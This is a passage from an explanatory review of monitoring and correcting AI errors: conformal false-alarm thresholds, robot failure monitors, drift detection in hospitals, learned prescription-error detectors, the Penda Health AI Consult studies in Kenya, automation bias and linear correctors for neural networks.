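Suppose a robot has completed 19 runs successfully, and the engineer will accept false alarms on 10% of successful runs. Then *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th-lowest score. If conditions haven't changed, the score from the next successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the new ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it is one of the two highest, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%.

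This argument works however the monitor calculates its score, but it needs enough successful runs. With only five, the formula requires the sixth-lowest score, which doesn't exist. A 10% target needs at least nine successful runs.

The guarantee also does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that gave every run a random score would meet it. Engineers can limit the miss rate in a similar way if they have scores from enough failed runs. The stated false alarm rate is an average across runs. If a fifth of the runs take place at night, a rate of 10% could mean 4% by day and 34% at night.

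The most important assumption is that the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. If somebody dims the lights after the 19th run and this raises the scores that follow, the 20th score will probably land near the top, and the formula's guarantee no longer holds.

### Robot monitors: thresholds and late alarms

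Robots that learn their movements are a good test of these thresholds, because small changes in the surroundings can disrupt both the robot and its monitor. Many now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for two such models in simulation. They set each monitor's threshold to give false alarms on 5% of successful runs, then tested it on new runs.

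A monitor that measured how long the arm had gone without noticeable movement raised false alarms on about 7% of successful runs. A learned monitor that read one model's internal values raised them on 26.5%. A third, which sampled several possible actions and measured how much they differed, raised them on 2.3%, which was below the target.

Even the intended false-alarm rate of 5% would have been too high for the first response the researchers studied, stopping the robot and starting again. They counted a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset. In 1,000 runs of the first model, about 137 fail. The monitor of arm movement catches 121 of these failures, but on average only after 133 of the 220 steps allowed, so stopping early saves the equivalent of about 0.09 resets per failure caught, or 11 in total. Each false alarm adds the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to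 repeat a run that was going to succeed. About nine false alarms would cancel out the savings, and the monitor raises about 63.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2% to 3% of successful runs. In the two main settings, no monitor clearly reduced costs compared with letting every run continue, though one did in some tests where the robot failed more often. These results depend on the assumed costs, and a simulated robot can't injure anyone. If a failure could crush somebody's hand, many more false alarms would be worth accepting.

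The alarms also tended to come too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulated robot's state every few steps, then restarted failed runs from each saved point to see whether they could still succeed. They counted a point as recoverable if they estimated at least a 50% chance of success. Of the first model's 66 failed runs in the main test, only 14 had a recoverable point if the robot carried on as before. That rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it paused, let go of any object and backed away.

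When a failure could have been recovered from by carrying on, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last point where recovery was possible. The short time available explains much of this, since alarms raised at random times also came too late for about 73% of the first model's recoverable failures. False alarms did much less harm when they triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, but even then no monitor was clearly worthwhile in the main settings.

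Standard detection scores hid these problems. A common score is the chance that a monitor rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one, and guessing would score 50%. All the failed runs in *RESCUE* reached the time limit, so a step counter scored 100%. The monitor of arm movement scored 97.9% on whole runs but only 63.7% on their early part.

A monitor can raise alarms earlier by assessing an action before the robot carries it out. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how a proposed movement would change the scene and how risky the result would be. For one model in simulation, adding this prediction to a monitor of the current image moved the average first alarm from 45% of the way through a failed run to 33%, counting missed failures as 100%. Detection also improved slightly. The comparison doesn't show how many failures a robot could have avoided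 with the extra time.

### Monitors that keep learning

Moving the threshold can't help if the monitor no longer gives failed runs higher scores than successful ones. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues tested this in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), using 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four models. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, an ordinary monitor gave the failed run the higher score 62% of the time on the task it was trained on. After a switch to a new task or a new version of the model, the figure was 53.6%, close to guessing. The test was severe because the monitor had to read the internal values of a network it had not been trained on. For one of the four models, the monitor was almost as poor before the switch.

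Their alternative updates the monitor's last layer after every run, based on whether the run succeeded or failed. It scored 65.6% after the switch. When the task doesn't change, it does worse than the ordinary monitor, scoring 56% on the original task compared with 62%. It also can't be used unless the outcome of each run is available.

Jadhav and colleagues also adjust the alarm threshold, using a version of conformal prediction designed for changing conditions. They raise the threshold by 0.045 after a successful run with a false alarm and lower it by 0.005 after a successful run without one. Nine runs without a false alarm therefore cancel the increase from one with, which pushes the long-run false alarm rate among successful runs towards 10%.

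In simulation, the overall false alarm rate was between 8% and 9%, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The method's guarantee allows this because it covers the whole history rather than each new condition. The guarantee also needs many successful runs to become useful. After 100, it ensures only that the rate is within 21 percentage points of the target, and after 1,000, within about 2. For each test on real-robot recordings, the researchers reserved only five runs for setting the first threshold. That is too few for a 10% target, so the study gives no false alarm rate for the real robots.

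### Watching for drift

The monitors described so far check one case or one run at a time. Others look for gradual changes over days or months, which engineers call drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. In a hospital, data drift occurs if the patients admitted are older than before, and concept drift occurs if a new treatment means that the same test results no longer predict death.

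The most direct check is to compare the model's answers with the correct ones, but those are often not known until later. If a model predicts death within two weeks, no one can score it until two weeks have passed. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how such delays affect the monitoring of a simulated mental-health classifier whose positive predictive value fell from 78% to below 70%. An alarm went off soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, later when they were delayed by a week, and never during the simulation when they were delayed by months or years. Monitors that used only the inputs or outputs gave no reliable warning.

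Many systems nevertheless compare recent inputs with older ones, because those are available at once. A common measure is the population stability index. Engineers sort the values of one feature, such as age, into bins and calculate

PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of recent records in bin *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share of older ones. If half of the patients in the training data were over 65 and three quarters of this week's patients are, the index is 0.27. The usual alarm level is 0.2.

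Small samples can exceed that level by chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm every day. With 150 records, it raised an alarm on about 12 days, and with 200, on fewer than two days. Singh used ten bins, so 50 records put only about five in each bin, and a count of two or eight is not unusual.

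Three statistical tests averaged at most 0.6 false alarms in 30 days, but one of them also missed almost all the drift that Singh later introduced. The low false alarm counts may make the tests look better than they are, because a daily test designed for a 5% false alarm rate should raise 1.5 false alarms in 30 days.

Inputs can drift without the model getting worse, just as a model can be right about an unfamiliar image. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested drift detection on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, simulating the use of a model that predicts death. They compared the model's recent outputs with its earlier ones, so their detector didn't need to know who had died. When two hospitals upgraded a heart test, the detector found no significant shift. When another hospital changed how often it ordered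 two other blood tests, the detector found shifts that came with worse predictions for some groups, including patients with respiratory disease.

The detector found no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but with two-week windows it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Retraining the model when the detector raised an alarm improved the model's predictions during the pandemic.

Studies of systems in real use mostly report simpler faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms. A weekly count of how often each algorithm ran revealed that two had stopped running. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer systems had cut off the images. The counts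 would have looked normal if the algorithms had run but given wrong answers. To find wrong answers, the clinic relies largely on staff who review the outputs and report problems.

Radiologists can also serve as a continuous check. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, suggests comparing an algorithm's output with the radiologist's final report, since its true error rates aren't available in real time. This works only if radiologists judge the images independently. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), staff at two British hospital groups reviewed the output of chest X-ray tools on past images in ten sessions over three months. At one site they agreed with the tools more often as time went on. They may have learned when the tools were right,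 or started checking less carefully, in which case the rising agreement would look like improving accuracy.

A hospital can avoid this by having experts read a small random sample of images without seeing the algorithm's answers. If the algorithm normally errs on 5% of images, a sample of 200 should contain about ten errors, and a rise to 20 would be unlikely to be chance. Rare conditions are harder to check. As in the local test of the collapsed-lung tool, a random sample would contain very few cases, so the hospital would need to find more known cases to learn whether the algorithm has started to miss them.

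## Do learned error detectors catch more, and does that prevent harm?

Learned detectors catch some prescribing errors that fixed rules miss, and a larger share of their alarms are correct. It is much less certain that they prevent harm. In a Kenyan trial with nearly 10,000 patients, clinicians wrote better notes when a language model checked their work, but the trial did not show that their patients did better.

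### How a detector finds an unusual prescription

Someone who writes a rule has to know in advance what a wrong order looks like. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, 2012) instead tested the idea that a decision is worth an alert if it is unusual compared with past care, because it may be an error.

Chin, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model*, describe a detector that learned from 1.34 billion outpatient prescriptions in Taiwan. It scores each pair of drug and diagnosis by how often the two appear on the same prescription. Scores of this kind usually compare the real number of joint appearances with the number that chance would produce:

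score = share of prescriptions with both / (share with the drug × share with the diagnosis)

Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 past prescriptions include the gout drug allopurinol, 5,000 list gout and 8,000 list asthma. By chance, allopurinol would appear with gout 100 times and with asthma 160 times. Each pair's score is its actual count divided by the count expected by chance, and a score above 1 counts as support. If allopurinol appears with gout 1,500 times and with asthma 120 times, the scores are 15 and 0.75. A new prescription for allopurinol passes if the patient has gout, but raises an alarm if asthma is the only diagnosis and no other drug on the prescription explains the allopurinol.

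The Taiwanese detector ignores dose, so it would probably not have flagged the order for 39 antibiotic pills at UCSF. Other detectors do check dose. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes software that estimates how likely a drug and dose are for a particular kind of patient, and flags the order if the probability is very small.

An unusual prescription can be correct. Chin and colleagues give the example of a 76-year-old man with epilepsy and an unsteady gait. He was prescribed six drugs that neither diagnosis explained, including methotrexate and an anticoagulant. He may well have had arthritis and heart disease that nobody had entered for that visit, in which case the error was in the record.

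The opposite problem is harder to fix. The method treats common combinations as sound, so it will miss a mistake that many doctors make. If doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, that pair will score above 1, and the detector won't flag the next one.

Chin and colleagues tested their detector on 596 prescriptions from two Boston hospitals, first in its original form and then with scores from about 600,000 local prescriptions blended in. Physicians had judged whether the diagnoses and other drugs supported each test prescription. The blended version raised 62 fewer false alarms, which cut the false alarm rate from 26% to 9%. But it also passed 27 unsupported prescriptions that the original had caught, and the miss rate doubled from 12% to 24%. The local data made the detector accept local habits, including some that the physicians considered unjustified. Opioids were the most common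 drugs among both the removed false alarms and the new misses, which Chin and colleagues attribute to different prescribing habits in the US and the country where the detector was developed.

Even the 12% is probably too low. The researchers chose equal numbers of prescriptions that the original detector had flagged and passed, and the physicians found about 10% of the passed ones unsupported. In an ordinary clinic, the detector would pass many more than it flagged. If it flagged a fifth of all prescriptions, it would miss about 37% of the unsupported ones.

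### Rules and learned detectors compared

Clinicians override most rule-based drug alerts. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites override rates of 62% to 95% from several countries, and 73% for the national alert system at large South Korean hospitals. A review cited in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 46% to 96%.

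An override rate doesn't measure how often people miss real problems, because dismissing a useless alert is correct. In the same review, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100%. The danger is alert fatigue, in which people who see many useless alerts get used to closing them and then close an important one without reading it.

Learned detectors have produced a higher share of valid alerts. Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, ran MedAware, a commercial product, on the records of 747,985 outpatients. It generated 15,693 alerts, and reviewers who checked a sample against patients' charts found about three quarters valid. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a review of ten studies by Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), gives the count as 96 valid alerts out of 126 and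 reports that three quarters of the valid ones had medium or high clinical value, so 57% of the checked alerts met both standards. The software searched old records, so the study couldn't show how doctors would respond to the alerts. The reviewers also examined only patients with alerts, so they couldn't measure what share of errors the software missed.

These systems find errors that rules miss. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes another MedAware study, at two Boston medical centres, in which the existing system would not have produced 68% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts.

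It also describes a comparison at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, where MedAware generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules. It says MedAware caused over eight times as many prescribing changes, which is true only per alert. The table applies the percentages in Graafsma and colleagues' review to 1,000 prescriptions.

| | Rules | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 371 | 4 |
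| Clinically relevant alerts | 59 | 3.4 |
| Alerts that changed practice | 20 | 1.7 |

On these figures, the rules caused more than ten times as many changes in total, but they also produced about 350 alerts that changed nothing. Some of the changes may have been minor, and one bad order can trigger several alerts. Still, a hospital that replaced its rules with the learned detector might lose a good deal of protection. Sheba used MedAware in addition to its rules, and 60% of MedAware's alerts came after the doctor had prescribed the drug, when something in the patient's record changed. The rules did not monitor patients in this way.

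A fairer test runs both methods on the same orders. Graafsma and colleagues report such a test, covering 412 patients at a French hospital. The conventional system missed 31% of the errors, and 54% of its alarms were correct. A system combining rules with machine learning missed 26%, and 74% of its alarms were correct. The gain in errors caught was modest, and smaller than the reduction in false alarms.

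Some hospitals have used a learned model to reduce the number of alerts. At a South Korean university hospital, Lee and colleagues' hybrid system for children's prescriptions cut alerts from 1,613 to 158 a month, according to the same review. In tests, 73% of its alerts flagged real errors, and it missed 19% of errors. If those figures held in daily use, the 158 alerts would include about 115 real errors, and the system would miss about 27 more a month. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the original 1,613 alerts doctors read.

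Jeong and colleagues prioritized catching every error in orders for anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Their system uses 44 rules about the patient, such as limits for people with weak kidneys, 1,129 rules about drug interactions, and a model that estimates whether a pharmacist would need to intervene. If a rule or the model flags an order, a pharmacist sees an alert and decides whether to contact the doctor.

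| Hospital | Orders | Alerts | Errors | Share of alerts that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 88 (19%) | 12 | 14% |
| B | 966 | 310 (32%) | 82 | 26% |
| C, September 2024 | 417 | 117 (28%) | 22 | 19% |
| C, December 2024 | 31 | 7 (23%) | 4 | 57% |

The system missed none of the 120 errors. But the tests lasted between one and five days, and hospital A's 12 errors are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 26%. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients had bleeding or clots.

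The learned model was also probably trained on many incorrect orders as examples of correct prescribing. During routine work at hospital A in 2020, pharmacists recorded errors in 1.1% of orders. When at least two pharmacists reviewed every order on two days in 2024, they found errors in 2.6%. Prescribing may have changed between those years, but the gap suggests that routine checks missed many errors.

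The same difficulty affects tests of language models. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes software that compares the doctor's directions for taking a drug with the version a pharmacy technician enters. The software flagged 95.1% of a set of past errors. Pharmacists had already caught every error in that set, so the result is weak evidence of how well the software would catch errors that pharmacists miss.

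Doctors can also become less willing to act on learned alerts. MedGuard, a commercial detector that uses the Taiwanese approach, ran for a year at a hospital in Taiwan. Liu and colleagues found that doctors' acceptance of its alerts fell from 72% to 51%, even though it raised them on only 2.3% of 438,558 prescriptions. Alert fatigue may explain the drop, but the number of doctors using MedGuard also grew from 17 to 44, and the later ones may have been less enthusiastic.

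Doctors could accept a MedGuard alert by adding a diagnosis the software suggested, without changing the drug. This improves the record if the patient has the condition, but a busy doctor could also add the diagnosis just to clear the alert. The study had no comparison group, and people from the company that makes MedGuard helped write it.

Hospitals used the learned alerts in daily practice in only two of the ten studies that Graafsma and colleagues reviewed. Most of the research therefore can't show how learned detectors affect patients.

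### AI Consult and the first study

The best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to the model along with a summary of local guidelines. The officer then sees a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell that they can open or ignore, or a red pop-up for a serious concern. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice.

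*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its officers access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it. After a month's introduction, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

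Those are relative reductions. Going by the paper's other figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so most errors remained. The tool missed many of them, since the physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits in which its last treatment rating was green. The ratings were still informative, because the figure was 68% where the last rating was red.

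Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Random disagreement alone would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it doesn't explain the result. The physicians' reliance on written notes is a more serious weakness. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, partly because it prompted them to add missing details, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The largest improvement, 32%, was in errors in history-taking and examination, where ratings depend heavily on what the officer writes down. OpenAI also funded the study, and its staff helped to run it.

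Access to the tool alone made little difference at first. Penda also ran it silently for the comparison group, recording the alerts those officers would have seen. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The reduction in treatment errors in the first month was only 4%, which chance could explain. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, coached the officers, and showed them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

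Penda's safety reports from those weeks include two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw an officer in the comparison group. The tool produced several red alerts recommending closer examination, but the officer was not shown them. An infant with low blood oxygen saw an officer whose tool produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because the pop-ups were still unreliable. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable.

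The study found no clear difference for patients as a whole. When called about a week after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain the gap, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed patients more closely. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The doctors who decided which cases counted as treatment failures did not know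 which officers had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). This result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a slight increase in failures.

The raw difference between the two groups can reverse after adjustment if the groups attended different clinics.

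| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients attended the clinic with sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic.

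Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal in their results, but the patient groups were very uneven in size. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. They also allowed for differences between individual officers in their analysis, which may have contributed to the reversal.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, although it depends on a statistical model. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, which makes such agreement more likely.

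### From alert to outcome

In the trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs. They judged 494 definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so, together 92%. They judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232.

The reviewers thought the officers' decisions about the advice were unjustified in 716 cases. Officers did not follow the advice in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases they had followed some or all of it. Partial compliance was therefore a bigger problem than refusal. For instance, an officer might order the test the tool suggested but keep an unnecessary drug.

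In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. However, they could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The researchers found little change in the specific decisions they examined. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics from officers with the tool and 79% from the others, and there was no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents a patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

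The trial may have found no clear benefit because it was too small. Its designers assumed the tool would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Judging by the width of the interval, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 23% reduction in the odds. An 80% chance would have required roughly 32,000 patients, with proportionately more officers. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, puts the number needed at about 139,000. The paper mentions needing more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rarer events such as hospital admissions and deaths.

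The earlier study also gives reason to expect a small effect. Physicians in that study found treatment errors in more than half of visits, but treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial. Most of these errors evidently did no harm within two weeks, perhaps because most common infections clear up anyway. If errors caused every treatment failure, and the tool prevented harmful and harmless errors equally often, a 13% cut in errors would reduce failures from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of that size, so its result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

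The comparison group may also have been unusually good. The trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some officers without the tool had probably just spent weeks using it. In the first study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes. If that learning lasted, the trial compared officers who had the tool with others who had already benefited from it.

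Treatment failure may be a poor measure of the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they expected. An officer who rightly refuses an antibiotic could therefore see more patients come back.

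Two weeks is also a short time. NPR describes a four-month-old boy whose illness looked like a cold to Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest and refer him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, the trial might not have recorded a failure within 14 days. (A fixed rule about heart rate could have raised the same alert.)

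The model's age is a weaker explanation. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, and newer models might well catch more of the errors in cases it marked with a green tick. But reviewers already approved of 92% of its red-alert advice, and officers fully followed only a fifth of it. A better model would get officers to follow more of the advice only if its alerts were more persuasive or less frequent.

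I think AI Consult probably prevents some treatment failures, but fewer than its effect on the notes suggests. The trial found no sign that it caused serious harm, though it was far too small to detect rare harms.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Penda's early tests show how easily a tool can produce alert fatigue. In one version, clicking to acknowledge a red alert triggered another check of the officer's unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. The tool also gave too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. The details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold for red alerts. Alerts also came too late for officers who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

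People can also trust a tool too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested the first kind in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received correct advice on every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors on three of them.

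The doctors given correct advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group scored about 62% on the cases with bad advice. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

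At Penda, officers ignoring advice looks like a bigger problem at present than officers following unsafe advice. If they followed unsafe advice as readily as other advice, they would have fully followed about 8 of the 42 questionable outputs among the 1,000 reviewed. The green tick could be a greater risk, because an officer who takes it as confirmation may stop looking for errors, and the physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick.

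Measures that discourage staff from ignoring alerts can also make them more likely to follow wrong ones. When Penda ranked officers by how many red alerts they left unresolved, it gave them a reason to read the alerts, but also a reason to comply with them when they were wrong. One officer complained that the tool kept flagging injections for patients who were vomiting and couldn't keep pills down, even when the notes included this.

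Long use may also weaken people's own skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of the examinations before and 22% after. The comparison was not randomised. By contrast, the officers at Penda seemed to learn from their tool, at least over a few weeks.

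The timing of AI Consult's advice may help, because it comments on an entry only after the officer has typed it, so the officer has to think about the case first. Penda considered waiting to run the check until the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but found that by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back.

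## When does automatic correction remove more errors than it adds?

An automatic corrector changes a system's output without waiting for anyone to agree. It can fix errors that a busy clinical officer would have left alone, but it can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Whether it helps depends heavily on how often the system errs, so a corrector that improves an error-prone system can make a more accurate one worse.

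### The balance

Suppose a share *e* of a system's outputs is wrong. The corrector detects a share *d* of these and fixes a share *f* of those it detects. It also flags a share *a* of the right outputs and spoils a share *b* of those it flags. The share of right outputs then changes by

net gain = *edf* − (1 − *e*)*ab*

The table shows how 10,000 outputs would be affected by a hypothetical corrector that detects 80% of errors, fixes 70% of the errors it detects, flags 5% of correct outputs and introduces errors into half of those.

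| | System with 10% errors | System with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs at first | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors fixed | 560 | 56 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 225 | 248 |
| Wrong outputs afterwards | 665 | 292 |

The first system gains about 3.4 percentage points and the second loses about 1.9. Break-even is at an error rate of 4.3%, so a team that improves its model but keeps the old corrector could move from a gain to a loss without noticing.

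These counts weight all errors equally. If the errors the corrector adds are more harmful than the ones it fixes, it must fix more errors for each one it adds to give a net benefit. In the first system, the benefit disappears once an added error is about 2.5 times as harmful as a fixed one.

A team can measure whether a corrector removes more errors than it adds by running it silently on cases with known answers. The right outputs matter most in this test because they usually outnumber the wrong ones. In the second system, the corrector would have to spoil fewer than about 0.57% of right outputs to be worth using. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would need to test about 530 right outputs and find none spoiled, by the earlier arithmetic for failure-free tests.

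### Linear correctors

Retraining a large model to fix a few errors is expensive and can introduce new ones. Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and other mathematicians at the University of Leicester proposed adding a small external device instead. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) write in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* that the device should be simple, leave the model's existing skills intact, learn quickly, and accept new corrections without undoing earlier ones. The device consists of a classifier that recognises risky situations and a new decision for those situations.

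The classifier takes the model's internal signals as input. An image network, for example, might turn each picture into 4,096 numbers before making its decision, so each picture is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The corrector multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, which is equivalent to drawing a flat boundary through the space. If a picture falls on the error side, the corrector changes the decision.

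Fisher's linear discriminant gives the corrector's weights in one calculation. It takes the difference between the average positions of the errors and the correct cases, then adjusts for the directions in which the data vary most. The original model doesn't change, so engineers can remove the corrector at any time.

It may seem unlikely that one flat boundary could isolate an error from millions of correct cases. The mathematical argument that it can is the stochastic separation theorem. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved a version for *M* points scattered evenly at random in an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1. For any ε between 0 and 1, the probability that a flat boundary can separate one more random point from all the others is at least

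(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)(1 − ρⁿ/2)ᴹ, where ρ = √(1 − (1 − ε)²)

The first factor is the chance that the new point lies within ε of the ball's surface, where a high-dimensional ball has nearly all its volume. A boundary just below the surface near that point cuts off a thin cap containing it. The second factor is a lower limit on the chance that none of the other points falls inside the cap. With 50 dimensions and ε = 0.2, the cap holds at most about four trillionths of the ball's volume, so even with a billion other points, the boundary separates the new point from all of them with a probability of about 99.6%.

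Simple boundaries can isolate individual points much more reliably in higher dimensions. In a test with 10,000 random points in a cube, they isolated about 27% of the points in 10 dimensions and 99.9% in 30. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin, 2018) gives a stronger example: in a 100-dimensional ball, the chance that every one of 2.7 million points can be separated from all the rest is above 99%.

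Real data don't fill a ball evenly. Later versions of the theorem allow many other distributions, and some don't require the points to be independent. The data must still be truly high-dimensional, and 4,096 numbers don't qualify if most of them rise and fall together. Also, no tiny region may hold a large share of the cases. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, 2021) accept that real data often form dense clusters that break this last condition, and they prove separate theorems for clustered data.

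The theorem also doesn't show that correcting one error will prevent the next. A boundary that separates one mistake from every other point in the set also separates it from the other mistakes. If errors were scattered as the simple version assumes, fixing one would not fix any others. A correction can carry over only if similar errors lie close together.

### The pedestrian detector

In the 2016 paper, Gorban and colleagues tested the idea on a network that detects pedestrians. They picked 25 false detections and built a filter for each. Every filter removed its false detection without losing any of 114,000 correct detections from the training images. They then trained new filters for street videos. The table shows the results for two of these filters.

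| Video | False detections removed | True detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 31 of 31 | 1 of 490 |
| ETH | 9 of 9 | 118 of 4,288 |

The filter reduced the number of errors by 30 on the INRIA video but increased it by 109 on the ETH video. Only 0.2% of the network's detections on the ETH video were false, so losing even 3% of the true ones added far more errors than the filter removed. For a car, missing a pedestrian is also worse than detecting one who isn't there, although the network may detect the same person again in the next frame.

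Each video had its own filter, so these results don't show how well a filter would work on new footage. Filters for a third video, from Nottingham, did carry over somewhat within that video, removing more false detections than were used to build them. Some of these detections may have been of the same object in successive frames.

### Do corrections carry over to new errors?

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024) later used new images to test a corrector they built for a network that sorts fragments of Roman pottery into five types (*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*). The corrector only approves or rejects the network's answer, without supplying a new one.

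The network was right on about 42% of 887 test images. The corrector rejected roughly 90% of the network's wrong answers, so it clearly detected new errors, but it also rejected about 70% of the right answers. Of the 157 answers it accepted, 69% were right.

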